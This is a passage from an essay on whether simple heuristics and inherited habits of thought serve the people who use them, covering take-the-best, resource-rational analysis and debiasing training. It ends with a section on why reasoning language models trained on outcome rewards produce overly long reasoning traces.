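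People may also help without calculating because calculation takes effort, but the game does not depend on that. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the reputational explanation with economic games. They found that concern for reputation makes people more likely to cooperate without weighing the cost, as a signal that others can rely on them. This supports the model's main idea, though a short game with strangers is very different from a friendship.

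Most people who help a friend without asking questions have not worked out a strategy for doing so. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the game suggest that they act on feelings, heuristics and ideologies, such as respect for principled people or an inability to imagine trading lives for money. Hoffman and colleagues show that evolutionary dynamics, in which more successful strategies become more common, can lead to cooperation without looking. Someone could therefore inherit the policy as a feeling that it is disloyal even to consider what they might lose by helping.

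In the example, this feeling serves her well if she values the payoffs as the outer criterion does. It lets her keep a commitment that she could not keep if she reconsidered in every round, and her partner benefits too. The feeling may be less useful when nobody is watching, because it would then earn her no trust and still keep her from learning what she would give up. That would be a drawback of a crude rule, not necessarily a conflict of goals.

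A conflict could arise if she and the outer criterion valued the temptation differently. Suppose the high temptation is a job abroad that would mean abandoning a family business. It is worth 40 when measured by its effect on her reproduction but 100 by her own standard, and both standards value everything else the same. The average temptation is then worth 11.8 to her, more than the 10 she gets from helping every time. No experiment has compared the two standards in this way. But if her loyalty evolved under the reproductive standard, it could keep her from asking about the job when she would be better off knowing.

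## The case that simple heuristics serve their users

Free evidence cannot hurt a careful reasoner on average if she knows how much weight to give it, but most people do not. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people therefore often predict better when they ignore most of what they could find out. If so, an inherited habit of ending the search for evidence early may be good for the person who has it, by her own standards.

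Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe how doctors can decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk by asking at most three questions, rather than combining all the measurements they take on admission. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if his heart is beating abnormally fast. This method classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

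A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where people use it. The same rule can therefore work very well in one setting and poorly in another.

A heuristic can also be a deliberation policy, because it includes a rule for when to stop searching. Todd and Gigerenzer reject the rule of searching until more information is no longer worth the effort of getting it, because calculating that tradeoff can take even more knowledge and computation than a theory that ignores it. The doctor avoids this extra calculation by stopping at the first answer that classifies the patient.

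### Two cities and three cues

The best-known heuristic from this research is take-the-best, which people can use to judge which of two things ranks higher on some measure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it against more elaborate procedures in computer simulations. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply it to 1980s data on homelessness in American cities. The table shows three of their cues, starting with the most reliable. A "yes" suggests a higher rate of homelessness.

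| Cue | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | No | No |
| Has a vacancy rate below the median | Yes | No |
| Is warmer than the median city | No | Yes |

1. Take the most reliable cue. Its reliability, or validity, is the share of correct predictions it gives in pairs where only one city has a "yes". The validity of rent control is 0.90.
2. Compare the cities on this cue. Neither has rent control, so move on to the next cue.
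3. Stop at the first cue on which they differ. Chicago has a low vacancy rate and New Orleans does not.
4. Choose the city with the "yes", which is Chicago.

This is correct, since Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New Orleans had 2,671. Someone using the rule never finds out that New Orleans is warmer. If she had counted the "yes" answers on all three cues, the two cities would have tied.

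The rule gets Chicago and New York wrong. New York had rent control, so the search ends at the first cue and the rule picks New York, where the rate was only 5,024. More information would not have helped much here, because counting all six cues in the data also favours New York, by five to four.

### A contest with regression

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with other methods on 20 real data sets. The sets covered subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school dropout rates, and each contained between 11 and 395 objects. Each method learned from half the objects in a set and made predictions about the other half.

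Multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, estimates the best weight for every cue. Tallying gives all the cues equal weight and counts how many favour each option. Minimalist is the same as take-the-best except that it takes the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
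| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | **71%** |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | **77%** | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best but lost 9 points of accuracy on new data, while take-the-best lost only 4. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked audiences to guess the outcome, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

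A three-point lead is small, and guessing would already be right half the time. But the heuristic lost no accuracy, while the usual defense of heuristics accepts some loss in exchange for less effort. Someone who would otherwise weigh the cues as regression does would have predicted worse by looking at the remaining cues, even if the effort of thinking had counted for nothing (λ = 0).

### Why ignoring information can help

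Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

When a method estimates the same pattern from many different small samples, its bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average estimate. Its variance measures how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

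In one illustration, the true temperature over a year follows a cubic curve, and each sample consists of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve has too few bends to match the truth, so it is biased. A degree-10 curve can match the truth, but it can also bend to follow the noise, so it changes a lot from sample to sample. The quadratic curve predicts new temperatures better because its lower variance more than makes up for its bias.

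Regression has a similar problem when data are scarce. It estimates a weight for each cue that accounts for how the cues are related, and a few unusual cities can change those weights considerably. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues and ignores the relations between them. When researchers ordered the cues by a method that accounted for those relations, the rule fitted known data better but predicted new data worse.

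Simple heuristics don't always do best. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that no weighted sum of the cues can beat take-the-best if each cue matters more than all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Only 4 of the 20 data sets had this structure. When cues are plentiful, tallying can do better, since many weak cues together can outweigh the best one when it is wrong. Even when the weights favour take-the-best, it may not do best if people have to learn the order of the cues from a small sample. In one artificial environment of this kind, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that take-the-best did worse than the version with the more thorough ordering.

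### Comparisons with machine learning

Outperforming regression may be too easy a test for take-the-best. In 2003 Nick Chater and three colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, and a program that builds decision trees. The task was to say which of two German cities had the larger population. Take-the-best did as well as the others or better when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more.

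Brighton objected in 2006 that Chater and his colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including those used to train it, which favours methods that memorise details. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 data sets found a similar result in most of them. Brighton and Gigerenzer are advocates of heuristics, but the objection is sound, and testing on new cases is normal practice in machine learning.

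A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average across the 20 problems, though it took days of computing. All these methods learned from small data sets. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the better method can change as the sample grows, so their results are weak evidence about programs that learn from millions of examples. The results are more relevant to people, who often must judge from a handful of cases.

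### A good answer to another question

The contests suggest that a rule for thinking less can be better for the thinker. Some inherited short cuts are also useful for almost any goal. To catch a high ball, a baseball player can fix his gaze on it and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This brings him to where the ball lands without his having to calculate its path. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that bats and dragonflies use a similar method to catch prey. The method may have evolved because it helped animals eat, but it works just as well for someone who wants to win a game.

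However, the contests measured whether a rule correctly answered a question the researchers had chosen. An inherited rule may accurately answer a different question. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a peahen that inspects three or four peacocks and mates with the one that has the most eyespots. If people had an equally quick rule for picking the partner with whom they would have the most surviving children, the rule could be highly accurate and still leave someone with a partner she dislikes.

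Suppose a woman has inherited a rule that picks the higher-status of two jobs 71% of the time, and the higher-status job is also the one she would enjoy more in 60% of such choices. If the rule's errors are unrelated to her tastes, it picks the job she would enjoy more in 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 54%, of cases. A perfect judge of status would do so in only 60%. If the higher-status job were the more enjoyable one in just 40% of cases, greater accuracy about status would make her choices worse, since a perfect judge of status would pick the job she would enjoy more 40% of the time and her rule would pick it about 46% of the time.

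With take-the-best, the outer criterion could enter through the order of the cues. If salary is the best guide to status, she will compare salaries first. If they differ, she will stop there and never compare her future colleagues, however much she would care about them. Stopping early protects her from noise when she makes a prediction, but here it would keep her from considering one of her own goals.

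People can correct such a rule if they learn from how their choices turn out. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people playing bank consultants used take-the-best more when feedback favoured it, and less when feedback favoured weighing all the cues. This is good evidence that people are not stuck with one rule. The feedback was about which company was more creditworthy, a question the experimenters had set. In ordinary life, the woman would also find out whether she enjoyed the job, and could give more thought to colleagues next time. But she will learn slowly if she changes jobs every ten years and never sees what the job she turned down would have been like.

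### Cues that other people control

A heuristic that serves people well may stop doing so when someone else can change the cues it relies on. The full version of take-the-best begins with recognition. If a person recognises only one of two options, and recognition usually goes with higher quality, she chooses the one she recognises. A firm can exploit this by advertising until shoppers recognise its name, without improving the product.

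Suppose a shopper always picks the brand she recognises, and that brand used to be the better one 70% of the time. Now half of the brands she recognises are familiar only because of advertising, and these are better than the alternative just 50% of the time. Her rule is now right 60% of the time, and she can't tell from the names which brands she knows only from advertising.

Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules cope well with change because the most important cues tend to stay important. April, for example, is likely to be rainy in northern places year after year. But unlike the weather, firms can respond to how people make decisions, and a firm has most to gain by faking the cue that decides what people buy. Decisions that depend on one cue are especially easy to influence this way. Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, quote Gigerenzer's acknowledgement that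 well-adapted systems "can be fooled and may break down" when lasting features of their environment change.

This loss comes from a changed environment, not divergent criteria. But it shows that a heuristic's past success is weak evidence that it serves its user now that firms can study it and profit from its mistakes. Feedback helps much less with a mortgage than with coffee, which she buys every week.

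### What the two sides disagreed about

Gigerenzer's work was part of a long dispute sometimes called the rationality wars. His opponents were Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists who studied how heuristics lead to systematic errors. Samuels and colleagues argue that, apart from their more exaggerated statements, the two sides mostly agreed.

Human reasoning can be judged by four standards. The first is whether people follow the rules of logic and probability. The second is whether a mental mechanism is accurate on the information people encounter today. The third is whether it is accurate on the kind of information it evolved to process. The fourth is whether it is as good as possible given its limits. A mechanism can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

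The disease problem shows how the two sides agree about the facts. When researchers gave it to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in percentages, 18% got roughly the right answer. When Cosmides and Tooby gave other people a version with counts, 76% did. Gigerenzer and his colleagues teach doctors to convert percentages into counts. As Samuels and colleagues point out, this could improve the doctors' judgement only if they had been making mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people often judge frequencies well.

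Some real disagreements remain. One is over Kahneman and Tversky's claim that many errors come from judging probability by resemblance, which Gigerenzer said was too vague to explain anything. Better experiments could help settle that. Another is over whether it makes sense to speak of the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer argued that, on a strict frequency view, it does not, so nobody can break the laws of probability by giving the wrong number for Linda. Samuels and colleagues answer that the correct response would then be "Huh?", not a number. Experiments on how people reason cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word "probability" ought to mean.

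Samuels and colleagues are persuasive about the exaggerations, but they sometimes treat one side's silence on a claim as agreement with it. Kahneman and Tversky's side had said nothing about how well mechanisms handle the information they evolved to process, so the two positions are compatible but not the same. More importantly, none of the four standards measures whether the reasoning gets a person what she wants. Stanovich's argument that genes and persons can have different interests is about that further standard, so agreement on the other four does not affect it.

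### Whose utility the formula contains

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, take a position between the two sides. Like Gigerenzer, they think people mostly rely on simple rules and do not calculate the best use of their time. But they use such a calculation to work out which rule would be best. In slightly simplified form, the best heuristic is

h* = arg max over h in H of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }

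H is the set of heuristics that the person's brain can carry out, and u is the utility of the resulting decision. The cost depends on the heuristic's running time t, the mental resources ρ it uses, and the opportunity cost λ of those resources per unit of time. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people never have to solve this optimization problem themselves, because evolution, development and lifelong learning have already produced good solutions for most decisions. They do not expect these solutions to be perfect, since the processes that produced them also had limited information.

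Any judgment made with the formula depends on u. Lieder and Griffiths cite research in which people had to judge, for example, whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right. People gathered more evidence before answering than they would have under the policy that earned the most points per second. But the experimenters decided how points were awarded, and someone who hates being wrong more than the points reflect may have been right to keep looking.

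Lieder and Griffiths describe u as the agent's own utility function, but when they discuss what shapes people's decision mechanisms, they refer to evolutionary fitness and the rewards from which people learn. Selection would favor the heuristics that score best on the formula with fitness in place of u and with λ, the value of time, also measured in fitness. A heuristic could then be the best possible for reproduction but poor for the person using it. Learning would fit heuristics to the person's own goals only to the extent that the rewards reflect those goals.

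In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes say that resource-rational analysis needs a theory of subjective utility, because without one researchers have too much freedom to choose the costs that make a habit look rational. They suggest a possible starting point in the work on optimal rewards that Lewis contributed to, which includes the simulated bird that searched for worms. That work would explain where u comes from, but it sets the agent's rewards to whatever best serves the outer criterion. A person could maximise such a u perfectly and still ask whether it is what she wants on reflection. In another commentary, Colombo (2020) accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. That seems right as long as the source of u is unsettled.

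The difference matters most for subjects that people care about but that had little effect on reproduction. Lieder and Griffiths expect thinking about topics such as astronomy or philosophy to be quick and rather inaccurate if people's beliefs about them rarely affect their fitness or the rewards they learn from. For someone who cares deeply about philosophy, such a policy would end their thinking too soon. Experience might correct it, but philosophers seldom find out whether they were right.

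## How far people can override inherited habits of thought

Suppose the woman who always compares salaries first begins to suspect that this habit serves her status more than her enjoyment of the work. Her suspicion alone will not change the habit. When she next has two job offers, she must notice that she is about to decide on salary alone, have a better way of choosing, and keep using it even though the old way is quicker. Psychologists have studied these steps mainly by trying to train people out of biases. Their experiments show how easily people can replace one habit of thought with another, though they do not compare what helps people reproduce with what people want.

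### Noticing a bias and knowing what to do instead

People have trouble noticing their own biases because they are aware of their quick judgements but not of how they reached them. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 56 experts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 116 master's students. Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person. These opinions had no detectable correlation with how much confirmation bias they showed on reasoning problems, so finding no bias in oneself is weak evidence of being unbiased.

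Even a person who wants to correct a bias may not know how. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read conflicting studies of deterrence. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little, but they were less biased when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. A similar instruction helped in a second experiment, in which people chose questions to find out about someone's personality. But people followed the instructions soon after reading them, so the experiments could not show whether anyone would remember to consider the opposite a month later.

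The better procedure usually takes more effort than the inherited habit, and people tend to avoid effort. They can therefore override the habit at first but return to it when they are tired or the decision seems routine.

### Understanding a bias without avoiding it

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two one-session training methods. One was a 30-minute video that explained three biases and how to reduce them. The other was a computer game, lasting about an hour, in which players searched for a missing neighbour, received feedback on their own biased decisions, and then practised on further problems. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 took another test two months later.

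| Result | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bias straight after training | 46% | 19% |
| Reduction in bias two months later | 35% | 20% |
| Knowledge of the biases before training (0–100) | 36 | 35 |
| Knowledge straight after training | 59 | 69 |
| Knowledge two months later | 48 | 51 |

People who watched the video became better at recognising and naming the biases, but those who played the game became better at avoiding them. In a second experiment on three other biases, bias had fallen after three months by 24% among people who played the game and 19% among those who watched the video. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly.

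The game players also improved on types of confirmation bias problem that the game had not covered. Two months later, they had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on these problems, compared with 0.24 on the types they had practised. The training therefore taught people more than the answers to familiar puzzles. But the new problems were part of a questionnaire about reasoning, which may itself have prompted people to be careful.

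### A decision that nobody connects with the training

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that reminder. Business students played the game and, in a separate class, solved a case about a motor racing team. They had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw and accept a certain loss. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine would almost certainly fail, so the correct choice depended on not stopping at the first graph.

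In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet had the training chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to race, which was the worse choice. The published article gives this reduction as 29%, but the abstract on the journal society's website gives 19%, which matches the figures.

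Students picked their own training sessions, so those who trained early may have differed from the rest. However, the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades and for the tendency to reflect. It also appeared among the 94 students who solved the case within three days of their session, where 48.0% of those who had already trained raced, compared with 72.7% of those who had not. How long the effect lasted is less clear. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% raced, which is close enough to the rate for untrained students that the difference could be due to chance.

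Most trained students still made the wrong choice, though they gave fewer reasons for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07). They did not give clearly more reasons against it, so they may have become less inclined to argue for their first idea without becoming much better at finding objections to it.

Randomised trials in education have found smaller effects than the game experiments. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 trials with 10,941 students. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and journals may have been more likely to publish the successful ones,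 so the true effect could be smaller. The review also leaves open whether the improvement extends to decisions outside the classroom.

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' account of the project, reports that games worked better than lectures and that confirmation bias hardly changed. Mercier and Sperber argue that this bias is useful in conversation, which may make it hard to unlearn. But it may also have persisted because the lessons were poor, and the game with personal feedback did reduce it.

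### Recognising when a rule applies

Longer training may achieve more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a semester-long course that taught five rules, such as ignoring money and effort that cannot be recovered. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy example, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have put into it. Most students accepted the rule at once and spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise it in less obvious cases.

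Bishop and colleagues compared 113 of these students with 284 in other philosophy courses. Students rated how strongly various facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). On the question about money already spent, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5. The trained students also improved on three of the other four rules. They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, but few students in either group had accepted it at the start.

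Sixteen months later, 94 students answered new questions. The 28 trained students averaged 1.9 on questions about money already spent, and the other 66 averaged 4.2. The gap was smaller on questions about whether a correlation proves a cause, where the trained students averaged 3.4 and the others 5.0. These results are impressive after such a long interval, but students had chosen their own courses and fewer than a quarter took the last test. The questions also had the same format as before, and one of the researchers had taught the course, so former students may have recognised the kind of test and remembered what the teacher wanted.

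The course suggests that people often have a suitable rule but fail to see that it applies. If so, the woman with two job offers may not need a better theory of choice. She may already tell friends to think about their future colleagues, and only need to see that the same advice applies to her own decision.

### Learning which strategy pays

People can also change a habit without noticing that anything is wrong with it. Lieder and Griffiths model people as learning from experience which way of thinking pays off in which situation. For each strategy, the learner predicts from features of the problem how good the result will be and how long it will take. She then picks the strategy with the highest

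predicted reward − λ × predicted time

and updates both predictions after seeing what happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparing two jobs on salary alone is worth 6 and takes an hour, while a full comparison is worth 9 and takes four hours. If an hour is worth 1.5, the quick method wins by 4.5 to 3. If an hour is worth 0.5, the full comparison wins by 7 to 5.5.

In an experiment published in 2014, Lieder, Griffiths and others had people practise two methods of sorting lists and then choose between them for new lists. One method is fast when a list is already nearly in order, and the other is better for long, jumbled lists. People quickly learned to match the method to the list, as the model predicted. If they had learned only which method was better overall, they would have used the same one every time.

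In 2022 Callaway and colleagues trained people to use a planning strategy that a computer had found to be best. Participants planned a route across a map and could pay to see the gain or loss at any location before setting off. In one version, the largest gains and losses were at the end of the route, so it was best to inspect the possible destinations first and stop after finding a good enough one. An automated tutor gave people feedback on each decision about where to look, not just on the route they chose. People learned more from this feedback than from conventional practice, retained the benefit over time, and did better on a harder planning task. The approach also worked in an environment with a very different pattern of rewards.

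These tutors teach a deliberation policy directly, including when to stop. But the computer can find the best strategy only because the experimenters have set the value of every location and the fee for looking. A tutor that used the wrong fee would train people to think for too long or too briefly, and an inherited sense of how much thinking is worthwhile can do the same. Ordinary learning has a similar weakness because it favours whatever feels rewarding, including relief after needless worry.

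### Changing the setting instead

It can be easier to change the circumstances of a decision than the person making it. A checklist that required the racing team to compare races with and without engine failures would have helped even a student who had never heard of confirmation bias. Presenting information in a clearer format can also help, as when researchers restated the disease problem in counts. Morewedge and colleagues give another example from fuel consumption. Over the same distance, going from a car that does 16 miles per gallon to one that does 20 saves more fuel than going from 34 to 50, though the second change looks larger. The better choice is obvious in gallons per 100 miles, because the first change saves 1.25 and the second saves 0.94.

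Default options require even less of people. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues cite, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination when given an appointment they could cancel than when given a link to make one. The employees did not have to notice a bias or sustain any effort. But a better default for vaccinations will not help them choose a pension or a job, whereas training might.

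Whoever designs a setting also has goals. An employer may choose a default because it suits employees, but a shop may choose one because it sells more insurance. People keep more control if they arrange the setting themselves. For example, employees saved substantially more when they could commit part of their future pay rises to a pension in advance.

Correcting a bias can also harm the person who has it. Morewedge and colleagues mention some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. A smoker with a more accurate view of the danger might smoke more, and be worse off by her own standards. Before changing a habit of thought, she would need to know how it affects her as well as whether it breaks a rule of good reasoning.

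### An override with inherited parts

A person who overrides an inherited habit still relies on inherited abilities and motives. Unease may alert her to a conflict, and she may persist because she wants to be right or to earn other people's respect. She can still drop the habits those motives once supported. In the critical thinking course, students committed themselves to a rule in front of others and often felt some chagrin when they broke it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that this commitment kept the students using the rule, though the researchers could not separate its effect from that of other causes, such as grades. Concern for reputation can make people argue for one side, but it may have helped these students reason better.

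People's failure to notice their own mistakes seems to be a tighter limit. In the most successful training, they didn't have to notice them unaided, because they got feedback from a game, a teacher or a tutor. Without such a prompt, nearly six in ten of the trained business students still chose to race. Therapies for worry and rumination likewise show that people can change persistent habits, usually with someone else's help.

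Feedback is harder to get when people are judging by their own standards. Nobody can tell the woman with two job offers which one she ought to enjoy in the way a teacher can mark an answer about correlation and cause. She can get some feedback by writing down how much she expects to enjoy the job she takes, and why, then checking a few months later, much as LaFreniere and Newman's participants did with their worries. She may find that salary affected her enjoyment less than she expected.

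## Why language models trained on correct answers reason too long

A language model in training gets far more feedback than someone who changes jobs every few years. It answers thousands of questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. But the mark depends only on the answer, so ten pages of reasoning get the same mark as ten lines that reach the same answer.

### What the reward leaves out

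A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. They then usually train it to imitate worked solutions, and after that they use reinforcement learning. The model writes several traces for a question, a checker scores the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring traces more likely and those in low-scoring traces less likely. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

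An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as a reward of zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. The total is therefore just that score, R, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

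training objective = E[R]

user's objective = E[R] − λ × E[number of tokens]

The penalty for thinking (λ) is zero in training but positive for the user, because she waits for the answer and often pays for each token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 extra tokens raise the chance of a right answer from 97% to 98%. Training favours the longer trace because the expected reward rises by 0.01. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user and a million tokens cost $10, she pays five cents for an average gain of one cent. Training can therefore favour reasoning that isn't worth its price to the user, even on the kind of question used in training. If a right answer were worth $100 to her, the same five cents would buy an average gain of $1, and the extra reasoning would be worthwhile.

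Developers limit the length of a response. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a training method, notes that responses that exceed the limit almost always score zero. The limit therefore discourages very long traces but doesn't reward the model for finishing early.

### How much of a trace the model needs

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how soon a model could have answered correctly. They divided each trace into steps, mainly at paragraph breaks and sentences that began with words such as "So" or "Wait". They cut the trace after the first step, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and made the model answer at once. They repeated this with the first two steps, the first three and so on, using about 30 evenly spaced cuts for long traces. Redundancy is the share of steps that come after the earliest cut that produced a right answer. If a 20-step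 trace gives the right answer after step 5, its redundancy is 75%.

They tested four models on 60 grade-school problems and 150 competition problems, with three traces per problem from each model. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 reached the right answer, and they measured redundancy only in those. They also had an outside judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, answer from the same partial traces.

| Model | Grade-school problems | Competition problems | Hardest competition problems | Outside judge, grade-school | Outside judge, competition |
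|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 69% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 91% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68% | 61% | 46% | 34% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 91% | 83% | 34% | 31% |

One of the most redundant traces was about the domain of log x². The first step was enough for the right answer, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote 85 more, some of them about whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. It needed all 45 steps in another trace, on converting numbers between bases. Redundancy was lower on harder problems because they needed more steps. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest competition problems and 19 on the hardest.

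The higher figures probably overstate how much of the trace was unnecessary. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces. A model that can answer after one step may hardly need a trace for that problem, but the experiment didn't test this by cutting the trace before the first step. The measure also counts the earliest right answer even if a later cut gives a wrong one, so a lucky guess makes the rest of the trace look unnecessary. The figures also depend heavily on who finishes the problem, and were lower for the outside judge. For Qwen3 the gap between the two measures was nearly 60 points, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that this model is especially good at extracting answers from traces in its own style.

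A step that turns out to be unneeded may still have been worth generating. For example, a check that confirms the first answer looks redundant afterwards, but it may have been worth doing while the answer was uncertain. Zhai and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the model still needs a step from whether it generated the step in vain. Their measure uses the correct answer, which isn't available when the model answers a real question. They also tried a rule that ended a trace once two steps in a row had the same last number. On DeepSeek-R1's traces for competition problems, this removed 68% of the words but reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before its final calculation.

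All four models date from 2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, which may be more or less redundant.

### A proof that reasoning should never stop

Zhai and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an answer is correct if and only if at least K moves have succeeded. At each step, the policy can attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. When λ is zero, the objective is the probability of at least K successes in the T steps before the policy stops. They prove that no policy with a finite expected T is optimal.

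The proof takes any policy with finite expected length and modifies it so that, whenever the old policy would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps trying until it has K. Every attempt has the same chance of success, so the new policy is certain to reach K successes eventually. The old policy makes a finite number of attempts, M, and Zhai and colleagues give the probability that all of them fail as (1 − p)^M. This is greater than zero, so the old policy sometimes gives a wrong answer and cannot be optimal.

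The mistake is in the last step. The formula (1 − p)^M is correct only if M does not depend on how the attempts turn out, but these policies can take earlier successes into account. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads needs two tosses on average, yet never finishes without a head. The new policy in the proof likewise stops once it has K successes. It adds at most K/p steps on average to the old one, so its expected length is finite. It also always gives the right answer, which makes it the kind of policy that the theorem rules out.

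The theorem does hold if the policy has no information about its progress. In the earlier stopping example, each step halved the chance of error, so with λ at zero, more steps would always be better. Real models probably have partial information about their progress. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found information inside reasoning models about whether an answer is correct, but this information is imperfect, so another check could still raise accuracy a little.

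This supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem. An outcome reward favours any further step that makes a right answer even slightly more likely, but it neither favours nor penalises steps that make no difference. Something else must therefore explain the 85 useless steps about log x².

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The mathematical model also assumes that extra steps never hurt, because a success is never lost. In reality, a language model can reach the right answer and then abandon it.

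Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's traces on competition problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth shortest tenths but only 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3 was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors also clustered among the longest responses to questions about what other people believe, most clearly on the hardest test. But difficult problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so these comparisons don't show that the extra length caused the errors.

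In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison by cutting the same trace at many points and generating 16 answers at each. They tested six models on mathematics, science and programming. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and by the end of the trace accuracy was 9 points below its peak. The loss was less than 2 points on one set of mathematics problems and 17 on graduate-level science questions.

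The 9-point figure is probably too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. If a model's true chance of being right were 50% at each of 20 cuts, the highest accuracy among 20 sets of 16 answers would still average about 73%. The change in accuracy from one cut to the next is a more reliable result. Late in a trace, accuracy mostly stayed the same, and when it changed, the ratio of decreases to increases was higher than it had been earlier.

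*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared small models whose training differed mainly in how strongly it penalized length. In most cases, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. With a length penalty, one model averaged about 6,600 tokens per response and solved 24.7% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. Without a penalty, it averaged more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%.

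However, Nohara and colleagues generated many answers to each problem and found that longer reasoning made the most common answer right more often, while individual answers became more scattered. A user who asks once gets one of those scattered answers, but someone who can pay for dozens of attempts and take the most common answer may do better with long traces.

Where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a shorter trace would earn more reward and save the user time. The extra reasoning is then an error by both standards, rather than a sign that the training reward conflicts with the user's interests.

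### Smaller penalties for longer mistakes

The training algorithm may cause some of these errors. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

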